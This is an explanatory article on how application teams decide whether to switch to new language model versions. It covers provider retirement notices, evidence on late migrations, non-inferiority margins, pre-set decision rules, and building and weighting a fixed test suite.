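# Choosing among successive language model releases for an application

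## Why applications change models, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most companies that build applications on one send each request over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by the amount of text. Each request includes the name of the model to use. Providers release new versions several times a year and withdraw old ones, so the team behind an application has to keep deciding which model to use, and changing the name in the request can alter every answer its users receive.

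A company might run a customer-support assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month. The assistant consists of a commercial model and a *harness*, the code around the model that supplies its instructions, context and tools and reads its output. The model version it uses now is the *incumbent*, and a version that might replace it is a *candidate*. To compare them, the team can keep a *test suite*, a stored set of inputs, called *items*, with a way to score the answers. One item might be a customer's question about returning an opened product, along with the company's rule on returns so that a person can check the answer. The *pass rate* is the share of answers that count as acceptable. If the incumbent handles the returns question reliably and the candidate does not, the team has found a *regression*. Upgrades often improve some answers and worsen others, so a candidate can raise the overall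 pass rate and still cause several regressions.

Running an item once does not show whether a model can handle it, because the same request can get different answers. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the provider's software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Picking "Yes" instead of "Unfortunately" early on changes the rest of the answer. Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the software pick the most likely token more often, but some providers are removing that option. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that includes it.

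### Model names and what stands behind them

A *snapshot* is a model name that is meant to stay fixed, such as the dated gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, such as the undated gpt-5. A name without a date can be either. Claude models have had undated names since the 4.6 generation, but each name refers to one fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Google's gemini-flash-latest, by contrast, moves with every release. Google pointed it at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a move only if the new version would break existing software.

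An alias does not protect an application from the shutdown of the snapshot behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026.

### Forced, optional and unannounced changes

*Retirement* is the date from which a provider stops serving a model version, which forces the application to switch models. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI said its 2026 shutdowns would improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to an email that a user copied into another forum thread, *Deprecation notice*. Providers promise quite different amounts of warning, and they do not always give as much as they promise.

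| Provider | Notice it promises | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, to January 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, to November 30, 2026 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days, to March 9, 2026 |

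Anthropic used to give longer notice. In January 2025 it announced the end of Claude 2 six months ahead, whereas every retirement for which it set a date in 2026 came 60 to 62 days after the announcement. A model's retirement date can also differ between services, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host.

A request to a retired model normally fails with an error, but Google has sometimes redirected such requests to another model. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change, but because applications kept working, a team that did not read the release notes could easily have missed it.

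A team makes an optional move because a candidate seems better or cheaper. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, costs 20% less than the version before it. The team can take its time, and it can decline to switch. In a forced move, the team can still choose among candidates, but it can't keep its current model. The suggested successor may be several generations newer, as when OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers who are leaving GPT-4o.

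The remaining case is an *unannounced change*, in which the behaviour behind a model name changes without notice from the provider. This can happen even to a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) fixed for the life of its name, but changes the software around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each token. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The application's own code stays the same, so the team will notice only if it keeps measuring the answers.

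### What happened at past retirements

Model retirements leave a public record on GitHub, where many developers keep their code and each saved change (a commit) has a date and a short message. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits from 2024 to 2026 that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories. Kim then compared the model names in the messages with a table of official announcement and shutdown dates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dropped commits that moved *to* the old model, and kept 5,139 matches. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

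Keyword matching of this kind produces many false matches, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. The others, for example, refreshed lists of models or mentioned the name for some unrelated reason. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown than among later ones, so the raw share of late migrations, 72%, was too low. After weighting each group by its rate of genuine migrations, Kim estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). Across the matched commits, the median change came 39 days after shutdown.

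The hand-coding only partly supports Kim's summary, which describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. Among genuine migrations after shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a production system, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some of the planned changes may have been repairs whose authors didn't mention the failure, and some of the applications were probably not in use. The 82% is good evidence that developers migrate late, but much weaker evidence of how many users encountered a broken product.

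Developers tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Only 14% of moves were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, whose users had a full year's warning. But leaving that API meant rewriting code rather than changing a name, which, as Kim points out, may itself have encouraged planning. In a regression over individual commits, notice about 2.7 times as long was associated with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late move. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because the thousands of commits share only about a dozen notice lengths. Across the 13 retirements, the correlation between notice length and lateness was moderate (−0.53, p = 0.06). OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for one preview of GPT-4, and 97% of the migrations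 away from it were still late.

Three other factors made little difference. Projects with more than a hundred stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, were as late as projects with none. So were projects that sent their requests through a layer of code designed to make models interchangeable. The 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements moved late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones, though the group is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

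### How applications broke

The most obvious breakage in Kim's sample was a hard failure, in which the provider returned an error and the feature stopped. Silent failures, which the readers found in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, could last for weeks. In these cases, the error-handling code turned the provider's error into something that looked like output, such as an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One dog-recognition tool answered "Golden Retriever" for every picture. A support assistant that failed this way might tell every customer that it could not help just now, while the company logged thousands of completed conversations.

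Changing the model name did not always restore service. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old model accepted, such as a limit on answer length or a non-default temperature, and 7.5% of the matched commits mentioned such changes. Teams that had pinned a dated snapshot to keep behaviour stable sometimes found that the pin caused the outage, although the readers agreed on this cause in only 6 of 118 cases.

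Most of the repairs were small. The median migration added 14 lines, and 93% of migrations just renamed the model in place. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the code changes added a line that tested or asserted something. Teams can test a candidate without mentioning it in a commit message, so the 4.5% figure may understate how many did. Still, these figures don't suggest that careful comparison is routine.

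Commit messages don't show whether the new model's answers were as good as the old one's, which is what the support company most wants to know. If an assistant starts misstating the returns policy, it raises no error, and nobody writes a commit about it until someone notices. The data also leave out private code, projects that changed models without naming the old one, and projects whose owners never repaired them. GitHub's search limits cut off results for the busiest months.

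### What companies report

The evidence for private companies is a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. In October 2026 it asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. No loss of performance was reported by 55%, while the other 45% said their company either had to rework the application after performance fell or returned to its earlier model.

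These figures are imprecise and may be biased. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the samples for its June surveys in the same programme as self-selected, and people who have had trouble with a swap may be more willing to answer questions about one. The samples are also small. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 162 respondents in the August round named a main platform for their AI agents. If the number was similar in October, about 76 would have swapped a model, and the 45% would have a margin of sampling error of about 11 points either way.

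VentureBeat did not ask why companies swapped models or whether the new model was cheaper. The 45% may therefore include companies that knowingly accepted a weaker model to save money, so it does not show how often a straightforward upgrade disappoints. Respondents also judged for themselves whether performance had dropped, without a common measure. The survey supports a looser claim, that among larger companies that follow this market, trouble after a swap is common and swapping takes much more work than changing the model's name. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, a company that stores and manages business documents, told VentureBeat that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, and that this is often untrue.

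The survey respondents reported that migrations took weeks, but Kim found that a typical migration adds 14 lines of code. The populations differ, since public repositories include many small projects with few users. The two results may also describe different parts of the same job. Renaming the model is quick, but finding out what the new one does differently and then adjusting the prompts and the harness could take weeks.

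### Why people cannot grade every release

Grading answers by hand is slow. Reading all of the support assistant's answers for one month, even at a minute each, would take almost 1,700 hours, the full-time work of about ten people. So the company grades a small sample. It can't reuse those grades for the next candidate model, which writes new answers to the same questions, and someone has to read those too. Each revision of the prompt also produces new answers to grade, and since answers vary from run to run, one answer per question may not be enough.

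A new model can come out before a company has finished switching to the last one. Google released four versions of its Flash model between May 19 and September 2, 2026, the last two only 20 days apart. Retirements also set a deadline for switching. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, which leaves little slack for a company that needs more than a month to switch.

Teams usually hand much of the grading to a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. A judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen. It also makes mistakes, which the team can measure only against answers that people have graded. The team therefore has to decide where its few hours of human grading will be most useful, and which releases to spend them on.

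## Deciding which releases to test and what would justify a switch

Most new releases will not improve a given application enough to matter, and a team can often find that out before grading any answers. Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged it not appreciably better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, the next model down. Mowshowitz also relays Anthropic's advice to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks and to start with the smaller Sonnet 5.5 when a person is waiting for the reply. A support company whose customers wait for replies therefore had little reason to test Fable 5.2.

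When a release looks relevant, the team can start with the quickest and least expensive checks and drop the release as soon as it fails one. Few models then reach the checks that take up people's time.

| Step | What the team does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and price limits | Reads contract terms, price lists and regional availability | Models the company may not use or can't afford |
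| Public benchmark scores | Compares published results | Models far weaker than the incumbent |
| Short run | Sends a few dozen stored questions | Broken output formats, slow replies, frequent refusals |
| Full test suite | Runs every item and scores the answers by code or judge | Unacceptable losses of quality, and regressions on particular items |
| Human labels | Has people grade a sample of the answers | Good results that came from the judge's mistakes |
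| Live traffic | Sends the candidate a small share of real questions | Problems that the stored questions missed |

### How the sequence works in practice

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly complete example from Verint, which sells software for contact centres. The company had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. It first removed models that failed its internal review of bias, privacy and licensing, or that cost too much to host outside the United States, which left eleven. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, could not reliably produce the structured format that the product reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt quickly fixed it, so it is worth trying simple fixes before rejecting a model for format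 failures.

Correctness tests eliminated three more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on those tests, but Verint dropped it because its median response time was 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the incumbent. The team could have found the delay with a short run before scoring any of the model's answers.

Of the five models left at the end, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated correctness, but all five were good enough. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model because it was the cheapest and the only one available in every region the company needed. It added Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. A team can look up price and regional availability in an afternoon.

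Price lists can mislead, though, because some models write far more tokens than others for the same task. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses measurements by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 led the firm's index, but it wrote almost four times as much as the median model, cost $26.54 per task and took more than four minutes to begin its output, which is too long for live customer support. The firm ran the model at its highest effort setting, which makes it reason longer before answering. A lower setting would be faster and cheaper but would probably score lower, so a team should take price, speed and score from the same setting.

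Legal checks can take longer than technical ones. GitLab, whose platform developers use to store and build software, has to give 30 days' notice before it moves a customer-facing feature to a new model host. That is half of a 60-day retirement notice. For urgent cases involving open-source models, GitLab has a five-day procedure that also puts the quickest checks first. Staff spend two days testing a small set of prompts and reviewing the vendor's terms, then two days running full benchmarks, and decide on the fifth. The team that asked for the model accepts that lawyers may still reject it after it has passed every technical test.

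The short run should also count refusals. Casey and colleagues treat "I don't know" as better than a confident wrong answer, but a support assistant that often declines answerable questions passes the work to human agents. On one of Verint's test sets, Amazon's Nova Lite declined 10.5% of questions, against 5.5% for the incumbent. A few dozen questions won't reliably detect a difference of that size, but they will show whether a model refuses every question about refunds.

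### Why a public score is weak evidence

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method, and an index averages many benchmarks. An index can therefore rank models differently from the benchmarks in the field a team cares about. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index from Epoch AI, a research group. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

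Models that tie on an index can also differ widely on one organisation's work. Epoch gave six models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra scored 17 points below Fable, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. This doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would answer a support company's customers better, since that work is nothing like Epoch's.

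Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models perform differently on benchmarks and at work partly because benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Benchmarks also often cover different subjects from the application. For example, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark around the fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of these fields, from chip design to quantitative trading, but not customer service.

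Checking many leaderboards adds little beyond checking a few. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows that two underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in a large table of public scores, so a few results predict most of the others. This makes public scores reasonably good for rejecting models. A candidate that does much worse than the incumbent on several varied benchmarks is probably weaker in general, though the predictions are unreliable for models with unusual score profiles. Public scores are much less useful for choosing between strong models. Similarly, *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that public rankings of software that makes predictions from tables of data did not carry over to companies' data. Those programs are not language models, so this supports the point only by analogy.

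*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking these questions about any public test score. Were the tasks published before the model's training data ended, so that it may have seen the answers? How strict was the scoring? Who ran the test, and with what harness? What score does the same procedure give on the team's own past work? A team can look up the answers to most of these, but it has to run its own test to answer the last.

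### How much worse, or how much better

The reason for a switch determines what the test has to show. If the candidate is cheaper, or the incumbent is about to be retired, the team needs to know that the candidate is not worse by more than an agreed amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*. If the candidate costs more, the team needs to know that it is better by enough to justify the extra cost.

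Suppose a candidate would cost the support company 6 cents less per answer. On 100,000 answers a month, that saves $6,000. The company estimates that each extra wrong answer costs it $2 on average, perhaps because some customers write again and reach a human agent. One point of pass rate is 1,000 answers, so losing a point costs $2,000 a month, and losing 3 points cancels the saving. The same result comes from dividing the saving per answer by the cost of a wrong one:

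margin = $0.06 ÷ $2 = 0.03, or 3 points

The margin does not depend on the number of answers, but traffic does matter for recovering the one-off cost of switching, which is $15,000 in this example.

| True loss of quality | Net saving per month | Time to recover $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | 2.5 months |
| 1 point | $4,000 | 3.75 months |
| 2 points | $2,000 | 7.5 months |
| 3 points | $0 | Never |

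Recovering the switching cost slowly is risky because the candidate will itself be retired. Casey and colleagues estimate that Verint is forced to migrate roughly every 12 months. Over 12 months, the support company recovers its $15,000 only if the loss is below about 2.4 points. It should therefore switch only if the test rules out a loss of 3 points or more and the best estimate of the loss is small enough for it to recover the $15,000 in the time it expects to keep the model.

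The $2 cost of a wrong answer is the least certain number here. If the cost is $4, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points, and if it is $1, the margin grows to 6. A company that can't settle the figure could use the smaller margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, likewise recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. Its own margin of 2 points is also about the smallest difference its comparisons could resolve. A test's precision determines whether it can rule out a loss of a given size, but the team still has to work out how large a loss it can accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number.

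The same guide warns against the common mistake of calling two systems equal because a test found no significant difference between them. The test may have been too small to detect one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes non-inferiority testing, in which the team starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse and drops that assumption only if the data contradict it. In the support example, the team can drop it only if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, lies above −3 points.

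Verint's results show that the choice of margin can decide whether a candidate passes. On its internal test set, Nova Lite was correct 0.7 points more often than the incumbent, with a 90% interval from −4.8 to +6.4. Google's Gemma 3 27B had almost the same result. Verint dropped both because it could not be confident that they were improvements, although its written procedure called for dropping models only if correctness measurably fell. Both would also have failed with a 3-point margin, but they would have passed on correctness with a 5-point margin. Verint could be this strict because several other candidates showed clear gains.

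If the new model instead cost 6 cents more per answer, its pass rate would have to be 3 points higher to break even, and about 3.6 points higher to repay the $15,000 within a year. If the incumbent already has a pass rate of 97%, no candidate can gain more than 3 points, so the team can reject any model at that price without testing it.

When the team has to switch, the margin shows whether it needs to improve the best candidate's prompt, or send more questions to people, before the deadline. The $2 figure is still useful for comparing candidates, because one extra point of quality is worth 2 cents per answer.

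### Settling the rule before the scores arrive

A comparison produces many numbers, such as pass rates by topic, reply times and answer lengths. If a team compares two equally good models on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of falsely favoring the candidate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. People who have spent weeks adapting prompts to the new model will be tempted to decide that this measure was the one that mattered. Writing down beforehand the main measure and the margin required to switch makes that harder.

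The rule also needs vetoes for failures that the company won't trade against savings. Suppose one answer in a thousand reveals another customer's order. The pass rate falls by only a tenth of a point, which costs $200 a month at the estimated $2 per failure, but the company would be exposing private data about 100 times a month. A sensible rule stops the switch after a single confirmed privacy failure, whatever the other scores. A test run without such failures doesn't prove that they never happen, so the veto should stay in force during the live trial.

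GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* make setting acceptance criteria the first step, before designing a test. One example is that 85% of explanations should be technically correct. According to the guidelines, a team using a new kind of measure may have to wait for users' reactions before setting a threshold. For a coding agent in 2025, GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Duo Workflow Rollout Plan* required a score at least as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 200 examples from SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs, as well as no more failed runs than before and a week of good impressions from staff.

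Those criteria are concrete, but they include no margin for chance differences in scores. With 200 examples, a model exactly as good as its predecessor would score lower almost half the time. The "good impressions" condition is also subjective, so enthusiasm for a new model could influence the result. Teams may also leave the template's criteria unwritten. GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Root Cause Analysis Rollout Plan*, for another feature, still has the template's instruction to add success criteria in the space meant for them.

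Someone also needs the authority to reject a switch. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* makes a central AI team accountable for configuring each new model, and the team that owns a feature accountable for its prompts, evaluations and rollout. That puts the decision close to people who know the feature, but those who adapted the prompts also judge the result. The support company could instead give that authority to its head of customer service, who has to deal with the wrong answers.

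### Skipping a release

Skipping an optional release means giving up whatever the candidate would have saved. In the support example, waiting three months for the next release forgoes $18,000 if quality would have held, which is more than the $15,000 cost of switching. Switching too readily is also expensive. If a better model comes out a month after the first switch and the company moves again, it pays the $15,000 a second time when the first switch has saved only $6,000.

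Once the current model has a retirement date, the company will have to pay for a switch anyway, so the $15,000 is no longer a reason to wait and time becomes the main constraint. GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a complex one, such as a new provider or a major version that breaks existing code. It aims to finish two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days, which is enough for a simple update but not for a two-month migration. A team that has skipped several versions is more likely to need a complex update, because changes in the provider's interface accumulate.

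According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams with automated tests can upgrade to a stronger model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no figures and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the claim is plausible because a team without a test suite has to build one as the deadline approaches. A team can skip releases fairly safely if it keeps its suite current and has already tried a likely successor in a short run.

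## Building a fixed test suite

A fixed suite gives the current model and the candidate the same questions and background material, so that differences between their answers come from the model and from chance. Teams have few settled conventions for building one. Consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a page on which NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026. Most published material is advice based on companies' own experience, with few measurements to support it.

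### Sampling real requests

The application's logs are the best source of questions, but a purely random sample wastes items on near-duplicates. The support company would get dozens of variations on "Where is my parcel?" and perhaps no question from a customer who disputes a charge.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, measured this problem at T-Tech, a company that runs language models for more than 200 internal applications. They sampled from about 100,000 monthly queries, many of which came from templates (fixed text with a few variable parts). A random sample matched the traffic almost perfectly but was repetitive. The average difference between its queries was 0.653, on a scale where 1 means that two queries share no words. Always picking the query least like those already chosen raised the average to 0.944 but badly distorted the mix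 of applications.

The paper's own method masks the variable parts of each query, groups the queries that then look alike, and samples from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 requests therefore gets ten times as many items as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. The sample was as varied as the second method's (0.953) and distorted the mix of applications less than half as much. The mix was still much further from real traffic than the random sample's, so the paper is too generous in describing the result as better coverage without a loss of representativeness.

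### Oversampling and weighting back

A team can correct a distorted mix afterwards. It sorts the items by type, multiplies the pass rate on each type by that type's share of real traffic, and adds up the results:

weighted pass rate = sum over types of (share of traffic × pass rate on that type)

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score for tasks built from employees' sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Common task types were included in proportion to their share of the sessions, and rare types were guaranteed a minimum number of items.

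Suppose 2% of the support company's questions are about disputed charges, but the company gives them a quarter of the suite because mistakes there are expensive.

| | Share of traffic | Share of suite | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed charges | 2% | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| All other questions | 98% | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Unweighted pass rate | | | 87.5% | 84.0% |
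| Weighted pass rate | | | 89.8% | 91.4% |

The incumbent leads by 3.5 points on the unweighted scores, and the candidate leads by 1.6 on the weighted ones. The weighted scores describe what customers would experience on average, but they treat every mistake as equally harmful. Over 100,000 questions, the candidate would answer 1,960 more ordinary questions correctly and get 400 more disputes wrong. If a mishandled dispute is more than about five times as harmful as an ordinary wrong answer, the candidate is the worse choice. The team should therefore also look at the score for each type of question where mistakes are especially harmful.

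When some cases are very rare, a team can keep all of them and sample only the common ones. The algorithm in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), for a test set on money laundering, keeps every illicit case and draws twice as many benign ones. Up to 30% of the benign cases drawn are ones that earlier detection models flagged as suspicious. Each sampled case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection (Horvitz-Thompson weighting), so a case with a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times. This weighting makes the total less stable, because one mistake on a heavily weighted case can move it noticeably.

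The task weights are only as accurate as the sorting of queries. T-Tech sorted queries by task with a language model, which agreed with people on 90.6% to 99.6% of them, depending on the task. Even a small error rate can distort a rare category. If a classifier wrongly filed 5% of ordinary support questions as disputes, the misfiled questions would outnumber the real disputes by more than two to one, so someone has to read through the queries sorted into rare categories.

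Teams should also draw the sample before they discard questions that are awkward to score. Otherwise the suite drifts unintentionally toward easy material. Lv and colleagues sampled sessions after only basic cleaning, and the final mix of task types stayed close to the original. They acknowledge that tasks requiring private services or credentials were still more likely to drop out.

### Adding past failures

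Random questions seldom include the mistakes a company most wants to avoid repeating. Anthropic advises teams to turn bug reports and support tickets into test items, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change, but cautions that its own small suites can't estimate how reliable an application will be in production.

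Past failures need a separate score because they bias the comparison. The incumbent got these questions wrong, so a candidate that makes just as many mistakes elsewhere will look better on them. Once the team has rewritten the prompt until the incumbent passes, these questions favor the incumbent instead. Anthropic recommends a regression suite that the application should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop is a reason to investigate.

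*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar frozen suite for regulated software such as clinical research platforms. When testers find a prompt that makes the assistant break a rule, they would add it to the suite permanently. Zhou recommends rerunning the suite after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, and after major updates to the documents. Testers would then look for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignore differences in wording. Zhou illustrates the framework with one assistant, sets no thresholds, and acknowledges that no study has yet evaluated it across several organisations.

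Every item also needs an expected result. Logs are a poor source of these because a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. A model can draft the expected answers for people to check. At T-Tech, annotators accepted 97.7% of the drafts for classification tasks and 85.2% for information extraction tasks without changes. Anthropic considers an item good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an answer. It also suggests storing one known correct answer per item to show that the item is solvable and that the scoring works.

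### Removing personal data and freezing the context

Support questions contain names, addresses and order numbers, which the company should not keep in a file that many engineers will open and send to several model providers. Lv and colleagues screened each session for personal identifiers, passwords and private web addresses, and replaced what they found. They then reviewed every task by hand, rejected any they could not make safe without changing its meaning, and audited all 281 finished tasks again before release. The support company also needs to replace details consistently. If it changes the order number in a customer's question but not in the order record, the assistant will correctly reply that no such order exists, and the item will count as a failure.

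The suite can also test for leaks. Zhou suggests planting made-up names and record numbers in documents the assistant can read, then prompting it to reveal them. A simple text search will find any that appear in answers where they don't belong.

Next, the team stores the material that the application supplied with each question, including the retrieved policy pages and the replies from tools such as the order database. Otherwise, if the company shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14 between two test runs, the correct answers about returns would change and the scores would no longer be comparable. The team should keep the irrelevant pages too, because real searches return them and they can mislead a model.

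Once the search results are frozen, the suite no longer tests the search itself. A candidate may also phrase its searches differently or ask for an order that the incumbent never looked up, and the recording then has no result to return. If the model chooses its own searches, the team needs a small stand-in database that can answer any reasonable request.

### Storing the answers

The team should save every answer in full, along with the model name, the settings, the prompt and suite versions, the number of tokens and the response time. If it later changes a scoring rule, it can rescore the old answers without paying for new ones.

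In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) used stored outputs to measure the effect of a rule change. Verma asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for output in a set format that limited the length of certain fields, and 28 of 178 attempts failed the check. Verma then raised the limits and checked the same 178 outputs again. Only 10 failed, so the old limits alone accounted for the other 18 failures. The recheck isolated the effect of the rule because the outputs stayed the same. A fresh run with the higher limits had a failure rate of 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for the recheck, but it differed in size and in the answers the model wrote.

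Old answers can't be replaced once a provider retires the model that wrote them. If the support company finds a flaw in its scoring a month after the switch, it can't rerun the retired model.

### GitHub's secret scanner

GitHub applied many of these steps to a model that helps with secret scanning, the search for passwords and keys that developers have accidentally published in their code. Many strings look like secrets but aren't, and each false alarm takes up a developer's time. According to GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, published in August 2026, the team aimed to reduce false alarms while keeping recall, the share of real secrets that the system reports, within a limit it had set beforehand. The team reran its test set after each meaningful change to the model, the prompt or the code around them. It tested one major change at a time, for example trying a new prompt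 and a new model separately before combining them.

On that test set, the system produced 95% fewer false alarms while recall stayed within the limit. This is the post's main evidence, but it is hard to interpret because GitHub doesn't give the size of the test set, the recall, the models or the initial number of false alarms. The figure also combines all the changes, so it doesn't show how much a new model contributed. GitHub treats the result as grounds for an experiment with real users, not as proof of how the system would perform for them. In an earlier post, *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, Wakabayashi wrote that evaluation on larger datasets and live traffic was continuing.

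The post also describes a failure that GitHub found only because its test cases kept the surrounding code. The model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong string because another value nearby looked more like a secret. A support assistant could fail in the same way when a customer mentions two orders in one message.

The rest of the post is advice, including a warning about labels taken from live systems. A developer who closes an alert may have replaced the password, accepted the risk or wanted to clear the screen, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false alarm.

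### Checks that need no judge

Ordinary code can score part of each answer cheaply, and it gives the same result every time. These checks can cover many failures. At T-Tech, errors in following instructions and formatting made up 37.9% of production failures, although code can detect only some of those errors.

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | The reply has the fields that the company's website expects | Wrong content in the right format |
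| Exact or numeric match | The refund amount is $42.50 | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Generated code returns the right results when run | Slow or untidy code |
| Required citations | The answer cites a policy page that the assistant retrieved | Whether the page supports the answer |
| Forbidden phrases | The answer never promises "guaranteed delivery" | The same promise in other words |
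| Refusals on answerable questions | The assistant answers when the policy page covers the question | Confident wrong answers |
| Length, latency and cost | The reply arrives within two seconds | Whether a longer answer was more useful |

Formatting habits can change between versions of one model family. In Verma's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrapped its output in code block marks, but doing so caused 41 of Claude Sonnet 5's 67 failures. Software that strips the marks before reading the output would have accepted 37 of those 41. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but mostly for different reasons. GPT-4o mini tended to write badly formed identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 wrote text that was too long, and GPT-4o often returned the description of the format instead of an answer in that format. These failures need different fixes, so the suite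 should record the kind of failure as well as the rate. Verma specified the format only in the prompt. Providers also offer modes that enforce a format, which prevent many of these errors.

Scoring code that matches answers too strictly can badly understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because the scoring code rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. A team that trusted the first score might have rejected a strong candidate, so Anthropic tells teams to read a sample of the failures before trusting a score.

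Very simple checks can help in choosing a model, as Verint's migration shows. Casey and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "according to" and "the sources", which customers had no need to see. Qwen3-32B used such phrases in 7.5% of answers on an internal test set with its reasoning mode on and in 2.1% with it off, and Verint dropped the reasoning version. The set was small, so the difference comes from a handful of answers. The search can also flag useful wording, since a customer may need to read "according to your invoice".

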